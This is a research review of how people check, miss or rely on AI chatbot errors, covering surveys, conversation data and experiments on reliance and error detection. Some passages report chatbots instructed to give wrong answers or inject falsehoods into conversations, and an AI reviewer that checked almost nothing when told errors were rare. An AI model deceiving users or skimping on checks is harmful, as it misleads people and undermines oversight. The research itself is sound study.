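The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and published the results in June as *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Of the adults surveyed, 49% use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information, and one in five use them for medical advice. More (60%) read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

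Among chatbot users, 58% said chatbots make them better informed and 10% said chatbots make them less informed. This doesn't measure accuracy, because someone who believes a false answer can also feel better informed. Among people who don't use chatbots, 45% said distrust of the information was a major reason and 30% said it was a minor one. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%) were more common major reasons.

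Pew had asked about trust in AI summaries six months earlier, in August 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 53% of people who had seen the summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. While 46% had little or no trust in the summaries, 72% found them at least somewhat useful. Those two figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% found the summaries useful despite having little or no trust in them.

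Many people think they can spot AI errors themselves. Good Morning America reported on a June 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, in which 29% of Americans said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident they could tell whether health information from chatbots was true or false. The poll measured confidence, which may come from real knowledge or from never having noticed a mistake.

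Chatbot users also trust news from chatbots much more than non-users do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, found that 44% of users trusted it, compared with 17% of non-users. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are usually right, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. If users don't notice many of the errors, their experience will also make chatbots seem more accurate than they are.

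### What people say about checking

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results, 33% said they always or often click the links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Half said they trusted the answers. Many said they treat the AI's answer as a first pass and verify answers about health or politics.

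Checking selectively is sensible if people can tell which answers matter, but people don't always click a link to check an answer. In the 2026 survey, the most common reason for clicking through from a chatbot was to get more detail, given by 51% of those who clicked. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* adds that 44% clicked to verify the facts and 43% to find out about the source. People could give more than one reason. A third of those who get news from chatbots also use them for checking, by asking how reliable a news source is.

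In the 2026 survey, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through to the news sources, according to the institute's figure quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Only 4% of all respondents across 27 countries and territories said they did this, but only 9% used chatbots for news, and 4 out of 9 is about 44%. The Decoder reported the 4% figure under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources", though it noted that few people use chatbots for news.

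Respondents may exaggerate how often they check sources. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember what they do and tend to give answers that make them look good. Those who use chatbots for news are also unusually interested in it, so they probably open more sources than someone asking about a tax form.

Surveys of workers suggest less checking, though they are weaker evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 employed Americans rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The survey came from Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. Telangana Today's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2026) cites a global study in which 66% of workers relied on AI output without verifying it. The 66% could include people who skipped a check only once, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the 35%.

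The National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* describes an April 2026 survey in which 78.5% of Americans had made a decision based on information from AI, but only 17.4% of AI users said they always verify it. The sample probably leaned towards heavy users, because just 2.4% had never used an AI tool to find information, while half of Pew's respondents don't use chatbots. "Always" is also a demanding standard, since some AI answers, such as dinner suggestions, don't need checking.

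### What people do in conversations

The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) looks at behaviour directly, using 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, taken from Claude.ai between 20 and 26 January 2026. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each conversation for 11 behaviours that the company associates with skilled use of AI. The other 13 behaviours on Anthropic's list happen outside the chat, where the company can't observe them.

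About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, which is Anthropic's word for a finished product such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users behaved differently in these conversations:

| Share of conversations in which the user did this | All | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on earlier answers to refine the work | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarified the goal | 51.1% | 64% | 49.3% |
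| Gave examples of a good result | 41.1% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified a format | 30% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Told Claude how to interact | 30% | – | – |
| Asked for a tone or style | 22.7% | – | – |
| Pointed out possible missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21% |
| Defined the audience | 17.6% | – | – |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13% | 16.2% |
| Discussed the approach before starting | 10.1% | – | – |
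| Checked facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

(Anthropic gave no separate figures where there is a dash.)

Checking facts was the rarest of the 11 behaviours, and its rate was 3.7 percentage points lower (a relative fall of about 40%) when Claude produced an artifact. With this many conversations, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Users questioned the result less when they wanted a finished product, even though they gave Claude more instructions.

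Users can catch a mistake by checking facts, questioning the reasoning or pointing out missing context. These three behaviours can occur in the same conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one of them is between 20% and 45%. More than half therefore contained no visible challenge to what Claude had written.

Anthropic offers three explanations for the drop. People may assume polished work is finished. They may be making things where facts matter less, such as an app design. Or they may check the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

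The most serious limit of the index is that it misses checks made outside the conversation. Someone who looks up Claude's claim on a government website and finds that it is right has no reason to tell Claude, so the index would record no fact check. It would also miss a doctor who compares an answer with what she already knows. The share of conversations in which anyone checked the facts must therefore be higher than 8.7%, by an unknown amount. For code, the share of unrecorded checks could be large, because programmers normally run what they are given, as Ptacek assumes.

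Anthropic adds that its users are probably early adopters, that one week on one product may not be typical, and that a yes-or-no label can't record a half-hearted check. The differences are correlations, so they don't prove that artifacts make people less careful. However, the figures were similar on each day of the week and in six languages.

The 8.7% is also a share of all conversations, including those with no facts worth checking, such as requests to polish an email. The index leaves out people who ask one question, read the answer and leave, although this may be a common way to pick up a false fact. Because fact checks are so rare, small classifier errors matter. If the classifier wrongly detected a fact check in 3% of the conversations without one, those errors would make up about a third of the 8.7%.

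The index counts conversations, not people. If one user in eleven always checked and the rest never did, the result would be about the same as if everyone checked one conversation in eleven. In the first case most users would have no protection, while in the second people might be saving their checks for the claims that matter.

### How students look for errors

A small study gives some idea of what people do outside the chat. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi open questions, including how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% mentioned some form of verification and the other 54% described relying on the student's own judgement.

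Of the comments that mentioned verification, 70% (about 32% of all 96 comments) involved other sources, such as lecture slides, a textbook or running the code. In the other 30% (about 14% of all comments), students asked the same model the question again, asked it for a source, or asked how confident it was. Huang and colleagues found that a model that is asked again may just repeat its error.

Students who relied on judgement looked for answers that were illogical, too general, too long or beside the point. Some treated a lack of sources as a warning sign, but an answer with an invented reference would pass that test. Several students also mistakenly thought that a model looks up answers in a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. Someone who believes this could easily take a detailed answer as a sign that the search succeeded.

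The 46% is a share of comments, and a student who described three methods could account for three of them. It doesn't measure how many students verify answers or how many answers they verify, because students were asked how they identify hallucinations, not how often they look for them. They were engineering students whose courses involve using language models, so they probably know more about the problem than most users.

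### Why workers skip the check

Checking takes effort, and workers may get no credit for it. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, tested whether people check less when they don't expect to be held accountable. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of whom worked in retail.

In one experiment, participants played marketing agency employees and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. One falsely said the shop was open around the clock, and another offered free shipping on every order when the real offer applied only to orders starting at $50. The researchers told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told the rest that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

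Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on "complacency", the researchers' term for deliberately neglecting to check AI output. Each extra point on that scale was associated with about 75% higher odds of approving the post with false opening hours and 60% higher odds of approving the one with a false shipping offer. Complacency had no clear association with approving the accurate posts.

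The retail workers showed the same pattern. They reviewed an AI summary that said customers liked a brand's colour options, although none of the customer reviews mentioned them. Long experience in retail made no clear difference, but workers' odds of approving the false summary roughly doubled with each extra point they gave themselves on a scale of readiness to use AI. This is a reason to be careful with the KFF finding that most users of AI health information are confident they can spot what is false.

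Another experiment distinguished between complacency and the belief that AI knows better. Participants reviewed an email that wrongly said an online-only car offer also applied in the showroom. Those who felt less accountable were more complacent, but they didn't have noticeably more faith in the AI's expertise. People can apparently skip a check even when they don't trust the answer much.

The other experiments looked at working conditions. Low accountability affected complacency most when the task was complicated and participants had several urgent jobs at once. When participants shared responsibility with a team, the more complacent ones were less willing to oversee the AI. Judging workers by results seemed to help. Complacency was linked to accepting errors when the employer judged workers on following procedure, but not when it judged them on the outcome.

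This paper is about whether workers expect to justify their checks, not whether anyone notices the mistakes. A worker may know that a report could be wrong and still send it because nobody will ask who checked it. Axios came close when it summarised a March 2026 paper, evidently this one, as finding that workers neglected validation mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

Le and Kunz call low accountability the "primary driver" of complacency, but their results don't support so strong a claim. None of their models explained more than 16% of the differences in complacency between participants. In two of the experiments, a tendency to defer to AI predicted complacency more strongly than accountability did. The main analyses also used participants' ratings of how accountable they felt, not their randomly assigned instructions. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable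 and check more, regardless of their instructions. Participants were also reviewing work for imaginary companies, so missed errors could not lead to customer complaints or cost them a job.

### Acceptance, blindness or distrust

People who don't check may have decided to accept some errors. The 18% or more who found AI summaries useful without much trust in them fit this explanation. So do people who verify answers about health and politics but not other topics. Skipping a check isn't necessarily careless, because a wrong answer about something like an actor's age rarely does any harm.

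Others may no longer notice the errors. Chatbot users' higher trust could mean that they overlook most mistakes, or that the chatbots they use are usually right. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because a user who has met few errors and a user who has missed many would give the same answer. The students, at least, still noticed errors. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked for examples, 58 of the 63 described experiences with hallucination.

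Many people also distrust AI in general but rely on it for particular tasks. Pew found that 48% of Americans under 30 expect AI to be bad for society and only 14% expect it to be good. Yet 66% of Americans under 30 use chatbots, a larger share than in any older group. Their pessimism may have little to do with AI's accuracy.

People who distrust AI's accuracy don't reliably check its answers either. In a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify summaries of sources, but had no significant effect on whether they verified the maths. Some lawyers still cite invented cases in court filings despite years of warnings.

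The experiments by Le and Kunz suggest that people can also skip checks because they are busy and don't expect to be questioned, even if they don't trust the answer and haven't decided to tolerate mistakes. This could explain some of the behaviour in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic didn't ask its users what they believed, and Pew didn't observe how its respondents worked.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people how much they trust AI, record everything they do with an answer (including in other tabs), and give them some answers with known errors. People who notice an error but use the answer anyway have accepted it. If people say they distrust AI but check nothing and miss the error, their distrust hasn't protected them. Without the known errors, careless users who happened to get good answers would appear to do as well as careful ones.

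## Whether people notice errors they do not check

In experiments with known false answers, people who look nothing up usually miss many of them. In one set of experiments, people who consulted a chatbot adopted nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers. Readers rate false answers as less accurate than true ones on average, but the difference is often too small for them to know which answers to reject.

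### How often people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people in total. They adapted questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles bring a wrong answer to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

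Each participant answered seven puzzles. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. Those who had one consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with a chatbot were also more confident than those without one (77 against 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), and their confidence didn't clearly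 fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some people earned money for right answers and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table shows what people did when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

| | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and solved the puzzle | Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong |
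|---|---|---|---|
| All three experiments | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| With a 30-second limit | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| With payment and feedback | 58% | 37% | 5% |

(The 14% may include people who ran out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.)

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. How often people followed the chatbot doesn't quite prove this, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed the chatbot had probably made the same mistake themselves. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. It was larger among people who used the chatbot a lot. In the second experiment, those who consulted it at least twice and had no time limit solved 20% of the puzzles on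 which it was wrong.

In another way, the puzzles gave people an unusually good chance of catching the errors. Anyone can test "10 cents" by adding up the prices, but they can't tell that a stranger's birthday is wrong just by thinking about it.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Nave as saying that when the AI is wrong, "you can end up worse than you were without it". This is true of single answers, but it is hard to call people's overall reliance on the chatbot in the first experiment foolish. They solved about 51% of the puzzles with it and 46% without it, even though it was wrong about half the time.

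People in another 2026 study did not have that excuse, because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was usually wrong on the questions asked. Their accuracy was 9% with the AI and 27% without it, and their willingness to admit ignorance was 3% with it and 44% without, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. If both measures are shares of all answers, the model's guesses replaced many more "I don't know" answers than correct ones. A chatbot that guesses instead of admitting ignorance may lead its users to do the same. This is an extreme case, since most people would presumably stop using a chatbot that was wrong so often.

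### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

Following an answer is different from believing it. Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, describes a review of research on hallucinated advice that Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey published in *Current Opinion in Psychology*. They separate three things that researchers often confuse:

- scepticism, which is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking
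- verification, which is using one or more sources to check it
- reliance, which is using the answer in a decision

The review examines existing studies and adds no new detection rate, but the distinction is useful here. Shaw and Nave measured reliance, so they counted anyone who typed in the chatbot's answer as a follower, including people who doubted it but had no better idea. Measuring scepticism requires asking people how likely they think an answer is to be right.

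Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers. Some saw exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The errors were the models' own. The researchers chose questions of varied difficulty, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

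In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Their ratings were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one only 59–60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. The models therefore had a fairly useful signal of their own errors, but their explanations didn't convey most of it to readers.

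These results give a rough estimate of the share of errors that readers miss, assuming the ratings of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. A reader who distrusts 20% of the right answers would miss about 70% of the wrong ones. To miss only 20% of the wrong answers, the same reader would have to distrust about 70% of the right ones, which would make the model of little use to them.

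People who saw exam questions also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Overruling it didn't make them more accurate because most of them didn't know the subjects. The models are old, so these results are better evidence about readers than about current chatbots.

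Reading for longer may not help much either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, in most cases with the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanation. The time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy. When people who had this help judged wrongly, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

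Readers did better in a more recent experiment. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true answer to each question and then been told to write a false one. People who saw only answers and no refusals rated the true answers 3.98 out of 5 for accuracy and the false ones 3.06.

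People did sense a difference, but 3.06 is just above the middle of the scale, far from the rating they would give an answer they recognised as false. The average also doesn't show how many errors people caught, because it would be the same if everyone had mild doubts or if half were convinced and half were not.

The planted errors were probably easier to spot than many real hallucinations, because the questions concerned common misconceptions and the researchers left out obscure topics. Many readers will have heard the truth about chewing gum. Real hallucinations are more often about obscure facts.

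### What readers go by

Readers who know a subject can compare an answer with what they know. Readers who don't have to judge it by features such as its length, detail, tone and fluency. These are poor guides because a model can write the same way whether it is right or wrong.

The evidence is clearest for length. In a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation (about 65–115 words), a short one (about 25–35 words) or none. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling whether those answers were right.

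The same experiment varied how sure the answers sounded. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. When the researchers looked only at ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they could know that the model might be wrong without knowing the right answer.

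This is a good argument for honest hedging, but a reader can't count on getting it, as the tests by Sadi and colleagues showed.

*When Hallucinations Travel* reports two studies, with 295 and 242 people, in which participants chose between medications after reading standard information and a reply from an AI. The severity of the hallucinations in the replies varied. In the first study, more severe hallucinations changed people's understanding of one of the risks and the weight they gave to how soon a drug starts to work and how long it lasts. A false claim can therefore affect a decision by changing how someone compares the options, even if they never repeat the claim.

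In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot. People were less susceptible to the chatbot's errors when it was polite, although politeness might have been expected to make them less careful. A chatbot's tone is still not evidence of whether its answer is true.

The effect of fluency is harder to isolate. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so never start to question them. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones.

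An example from Steyvers and colleagues shows why these cues fail on unfamiliar subjects. They asked GPT-3.5 what a moving cart and a stationary one have in common after they collide and stick together. It correctly answered that they have the same velocity. But when the researchers told it to sound sure and be brief, it explained that velocity "is conserved in collisions", when in fact momentum is conserved. Someone who remembers school physics will notice the error, but nothing in the style of this crisp, technical explanation would alert anyone else.

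Readers may also remember the errors they miss. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot inserted small falsehoods into conversations. People later had more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. The falsehoods were deliberate, but a reader who doesn't notice an accidental one is no better protected.

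### When the chatbot declines to answer

Since readers are poor at spotting false answers, it would help if chatbots more often declined to answer instead of giving false ones. Nahar and colleagues tested how people react to such refusals. Some participants saw no refusals, while others saw two or four among their 18 replies. In some refusals the AI said only that it was unable to answer, and in others it also gave a reason, such as having found conflicting information.

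People were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. Refusals that gave no reason scored about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason raised the score to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no clear difference when they were more frequent.

People preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Developers who train models on ratings like these reward guessing, as most benchmarks do.

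However, the refusals didn't clearly affect the average ratings participants gave the chatbot at the end for qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and usefulness. But participants who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher, on a five-point scale, than the ones that sometimes did. These participants were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they needed the refusals most.

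Refusals also didn't lead people to rate the chatbot's other answers as more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as good judgement.

But in this experiment, the researchers replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with refusals, so exactly half of the chatbot's remaining answers were false in every group. Participants were right not to trust those answers more. If a chatbot declined the questions it would have got wrong, a smaller share of its answers would be false, but it is still unclear whether users would notice.

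### When the chatbot corrects the user

Sometimes a user makes a false statement and the chatbot corrects it. In the earlier tests on altered news questions, models often flagged a false detail. A correction helps only if the user notices and understands it, and *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives reason to doubt that users do.

The researchers put false statements from exam questions into requests for help. One such statement was that sunspots increase every hundred years. In some requests, a student asked for search terms or study resources on the statement, and in others a professor asked for similar help. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, replied in five languages. Across these student and professor requests, 65% of replies pushed back in some way, but usually fewer than half of those said outright that the statement was wrong. The others used phrases such as "is increasingly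 viewed as an oversimplification". In 29% of all replies, the model mixed pushback with praise or agreement.

The researchers then recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers online. Each person saw five replies of one kind: an outright correction, indirect pushback, agreement followed by indirect pushback, or agreement alone. They rated the accuracy of the false statement before and after reading each reply.

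Among English and German speakers, only outright corrections reliably changed people's minds in the right direction. After indirect pushback, 29% of ratings in each language called the false statement inaccurate. Even after an outright correction from the model, fewer than half did (47% in English and 44% in German).

The results differed for the Chinese speakers, for whom only agreement followed by indirect pushback made a significant difference. This group was also better educated than the other two, so language may explain little of the contrast.

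The task made the corrections easy to miss. The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about errors, and asked them to pick out three search terms from each reply. The model's replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, with pushback in only two or three of them. The topics were also hard, and some people may have seen the correction without believing it. People would probably do better if they had asked whether the statement was true and received a short reply. Still, people often ask a chatbot about one thing while holding a mistaken belief about another.

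### What helps people catch errors

People can catch many more errors when they have an incentive to be right and get feedback on their answers. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

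The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which mattered more. The study with Step 3.5 Flash suggests that money alone has less effect. The Next Web reports that financial incentives in that study raised accuracy only from 9% to 16%, well below the 27% that people managed without AI. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and models. But if feedback accounted for most of the effect, ordinary users are at a disadvantage, because nobody tells them after each answer whether the chatbot was right.

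In the pooled results from Shaw and Nave, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves. By contrast, an increase of one standard deviation in trust in AI, roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth, more than quadrupled the odds of following the wrong answer instead of correcting it.

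None of these experiments directly compares experts with non-experts on questions in the experts' field. Knowledge must help when it covers the exact claim, as with the journalists who knew the stories in the European broadcasters' study. General experience may not be enough. Working in retail made no clear difference in the earlier test, since someone who knows retail still doesn't know what a particular set of customer reviews contains.

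Telling people to be sceptical doesn't seem to work well either. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on sorting images of geometric shapes and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that urging participants to distrust the advice didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Sorting shapes is quite unlike reading a chatbot's answer, but the same problem could easily arise there. A general warning doesn't show which answers are wrong, so people who heed it may reject good advice along with the bad.

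## Whether fewer errors mean less harm

Fewer errors normally mean less harm, but some of the gain disappears if people check less, use the model more, or rely on it for more important work. Experiments with X-rays and luggage suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In most cases, though, the share they missed rose by much less than the number of targets fell.

### A simple model of harm

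Four numbers determine how much harm a model's errors do:

expected harm = claims acted on × error rate × miss rate × cost per uncaught error

The miss rate is the share of the model's errors that the user fails to notice before acting on them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people take 1,000 claims from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and they miss 30% of its errors. The model makes 100 errors and 30 go unnoticed. A better model is wrong only 2% of the time, but people trust it more and miss 90% of its errors, so it makes 20 errors and 18 go unnoticed. If people also use the better model twice as much, 36 errors go unnoticed, more than with the worse model. However, the chance that a given claim contains an unnoticed error has fallen from 3% to 1.8%, and people get twice as much use out of the model, so the higher total doesn't prove that they are worse off.

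A miss rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how much damage carelessness can do. In this example the errors fall to a fifth. If use stays the same and people were missing more than a fifth of errors before the drop, fewer errors will get through after it. In the experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who consulted the chatbot followed 73% of its wrong answers. For people like that, cutting the error rate by more than about 27% leaves fewer uncaught errors, even if they start following every wrong answer.

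If a careful editor who misses only 5% of errors stopped checking, the model's errors would have to fall to a twentieth of their old level just to keep the number of missed errors from rising. Growing complacency is therefore mainly a danger where people check well now.

### Whether people miss more when errors are rare

Researchers studied complacency about machines long before chatbots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this work, found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Le and Kunz found a similar pattern with AI-written posts and summaries.

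The most worrying result is that recruiters judged job applications less accurately with a better algorithm than with a worse one. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, gave some of them an algorithm's recommendations, and varied how good those recommendations were. Recruiters with the worse algorithm spent more time and effort on the applications. Dell'Acqua argues that a better algorithm gives people less reason to stay attentive. If chatbots have the same effect, a better model could lead to worse decisions. But chatbot users can look up many of a chatbot's claims, while a recruiter can't look up who the best candidate is.

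Research on rare targets measures the miss rate more directly. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session. This time half of the images they read showed cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

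The comparison is confounded because the radiologists were doing their real job the first time but knew they were in an experiment the second time. But they presumably tried harder when the patients seemed real, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result. Evans and colleagues suggest that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and hesitate to report a doubtful case. Other experiments without this confound had similar results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

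These results support the claim that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but not the claim that they miss more errors in total. If half of 1,000 mammograms show cancer, a 12% miss rate means 60 missed cancers. If 1% show cancer, a 30% miss rate means 3, because the number of cancers falls fifty-fold while the miss rate rises two and a half times. In the baggage search, the miss rate rose fourfold, but targets were fifty times rarer, so the number of misses per 1,000 bags also fell.

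The evidence is less clear for extremely rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the items had appeared at exactly 1% and 0.15%, players would have missed 0.8 of the more common items per 1,000 searches and 1.1 of the rarer ones. Because the actual frequencies were above 1% and below 0.15%, either group could have accounted for more misses.

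The effect has exceptions. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) showed that people miss far fewer rare targets when they can correct a hasty answer. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later work found this helps only marginally when the search is difficult. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity in a task that seems to have been fairly easy. If the same is true of text, rarity will matter most for errors that are already hard to see.

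It is uncertain how far any of this applies to chatbots. Radiologists are looking for cancers, while most people reading a chatbot's answer aren't looking for errors, so chatbot users may do worse at finding them. But users can take their time, look up a claim, and concentrate on the kinds of answer that models often get wrong, such as obscure references, whereas a radiologist has to decide from the image.

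The best test would vary a language model's error rate and count the errors people miss. Nobody seems to have published one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the error rate in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, but they measured how much people wanted to use the tool. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool on new diagrams, each with a 50-cent reward for success. The average bid fell from 27 cents with one failure to 24 cents with three and 21 cents with five.

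So people do use a tool more when they see it fail less, which raises the number of claims acted on in the formula. But they responded only weakly. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and wanted only to maximise winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The errors were also easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them people would have missed otherwise.

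The share of errors that users miss can rise even if they stay just as attentive, because better models may stop making obvious errors first. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Suppose a model makes 100 large errors and 100 small ones, and its successor makes only the 100 small ones. At those rates, the share of errors missed would rise from 58% to 71%, but the number missed would fall from 116 to 71.

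### Why sensible checking may let through as many errors as before

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible worker should spend checking an AI's draft, and finds that a better model can leave the number of uncaught errors unchanged. The share of errors missed can therefore rise without the worker becoming complacent.

In Lijo's model, a draft contains an error with probability q, and κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having missed it is e^(−V/κ). An error costs R minutes to fix if the worker finds it and c minutes later on if not. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while it saves more than a minute on average:

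1. The chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/κ).
2. The chance of finding such an error in the next minute is about 1/κ.
3. Finding it saves c − R minutes.
4. Multiplying these together gives the value of one more minute. The worker stops when that value falls to 1, which happens when q × e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R).

The left side of the last equation is the share of drafts that still contain an error when the worker stops checking. The right side doesn't include q, so that share is the same however good the model is, as long as some checking is still worthwhile. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which makes the share 5/590, or about 0.85%.

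| Model's error rate | Minutes spent checking | Miss rate | Uncaught errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 5 |

When the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, this worker spends eight fewer minutes checking each draft and lets through just as many errors. Uncaught errors become rarer only once the model is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time.

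The exact result depends on the assumptions, including that the worker knows the error rate. A worker who thinks the model is ten times as reliable as it is will stop checking too soon. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, this worker lets through ten times as many errors and loses an average of 33.5 minutes per draft, including the later damage. In this example, a worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses much less time, about 7 minutes.

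Lijo tested part of this question on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs containing nine financial figures against company filings, with instructions that counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. When the reviewer was correctly told that 30% of the drafts contained an error, no errors got through. When it was told 3% instead, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed. These results are not direct evidence about people, but they matter to anyone who uses one model to check another, because the checking model may check very little if it is told that errors are rare.

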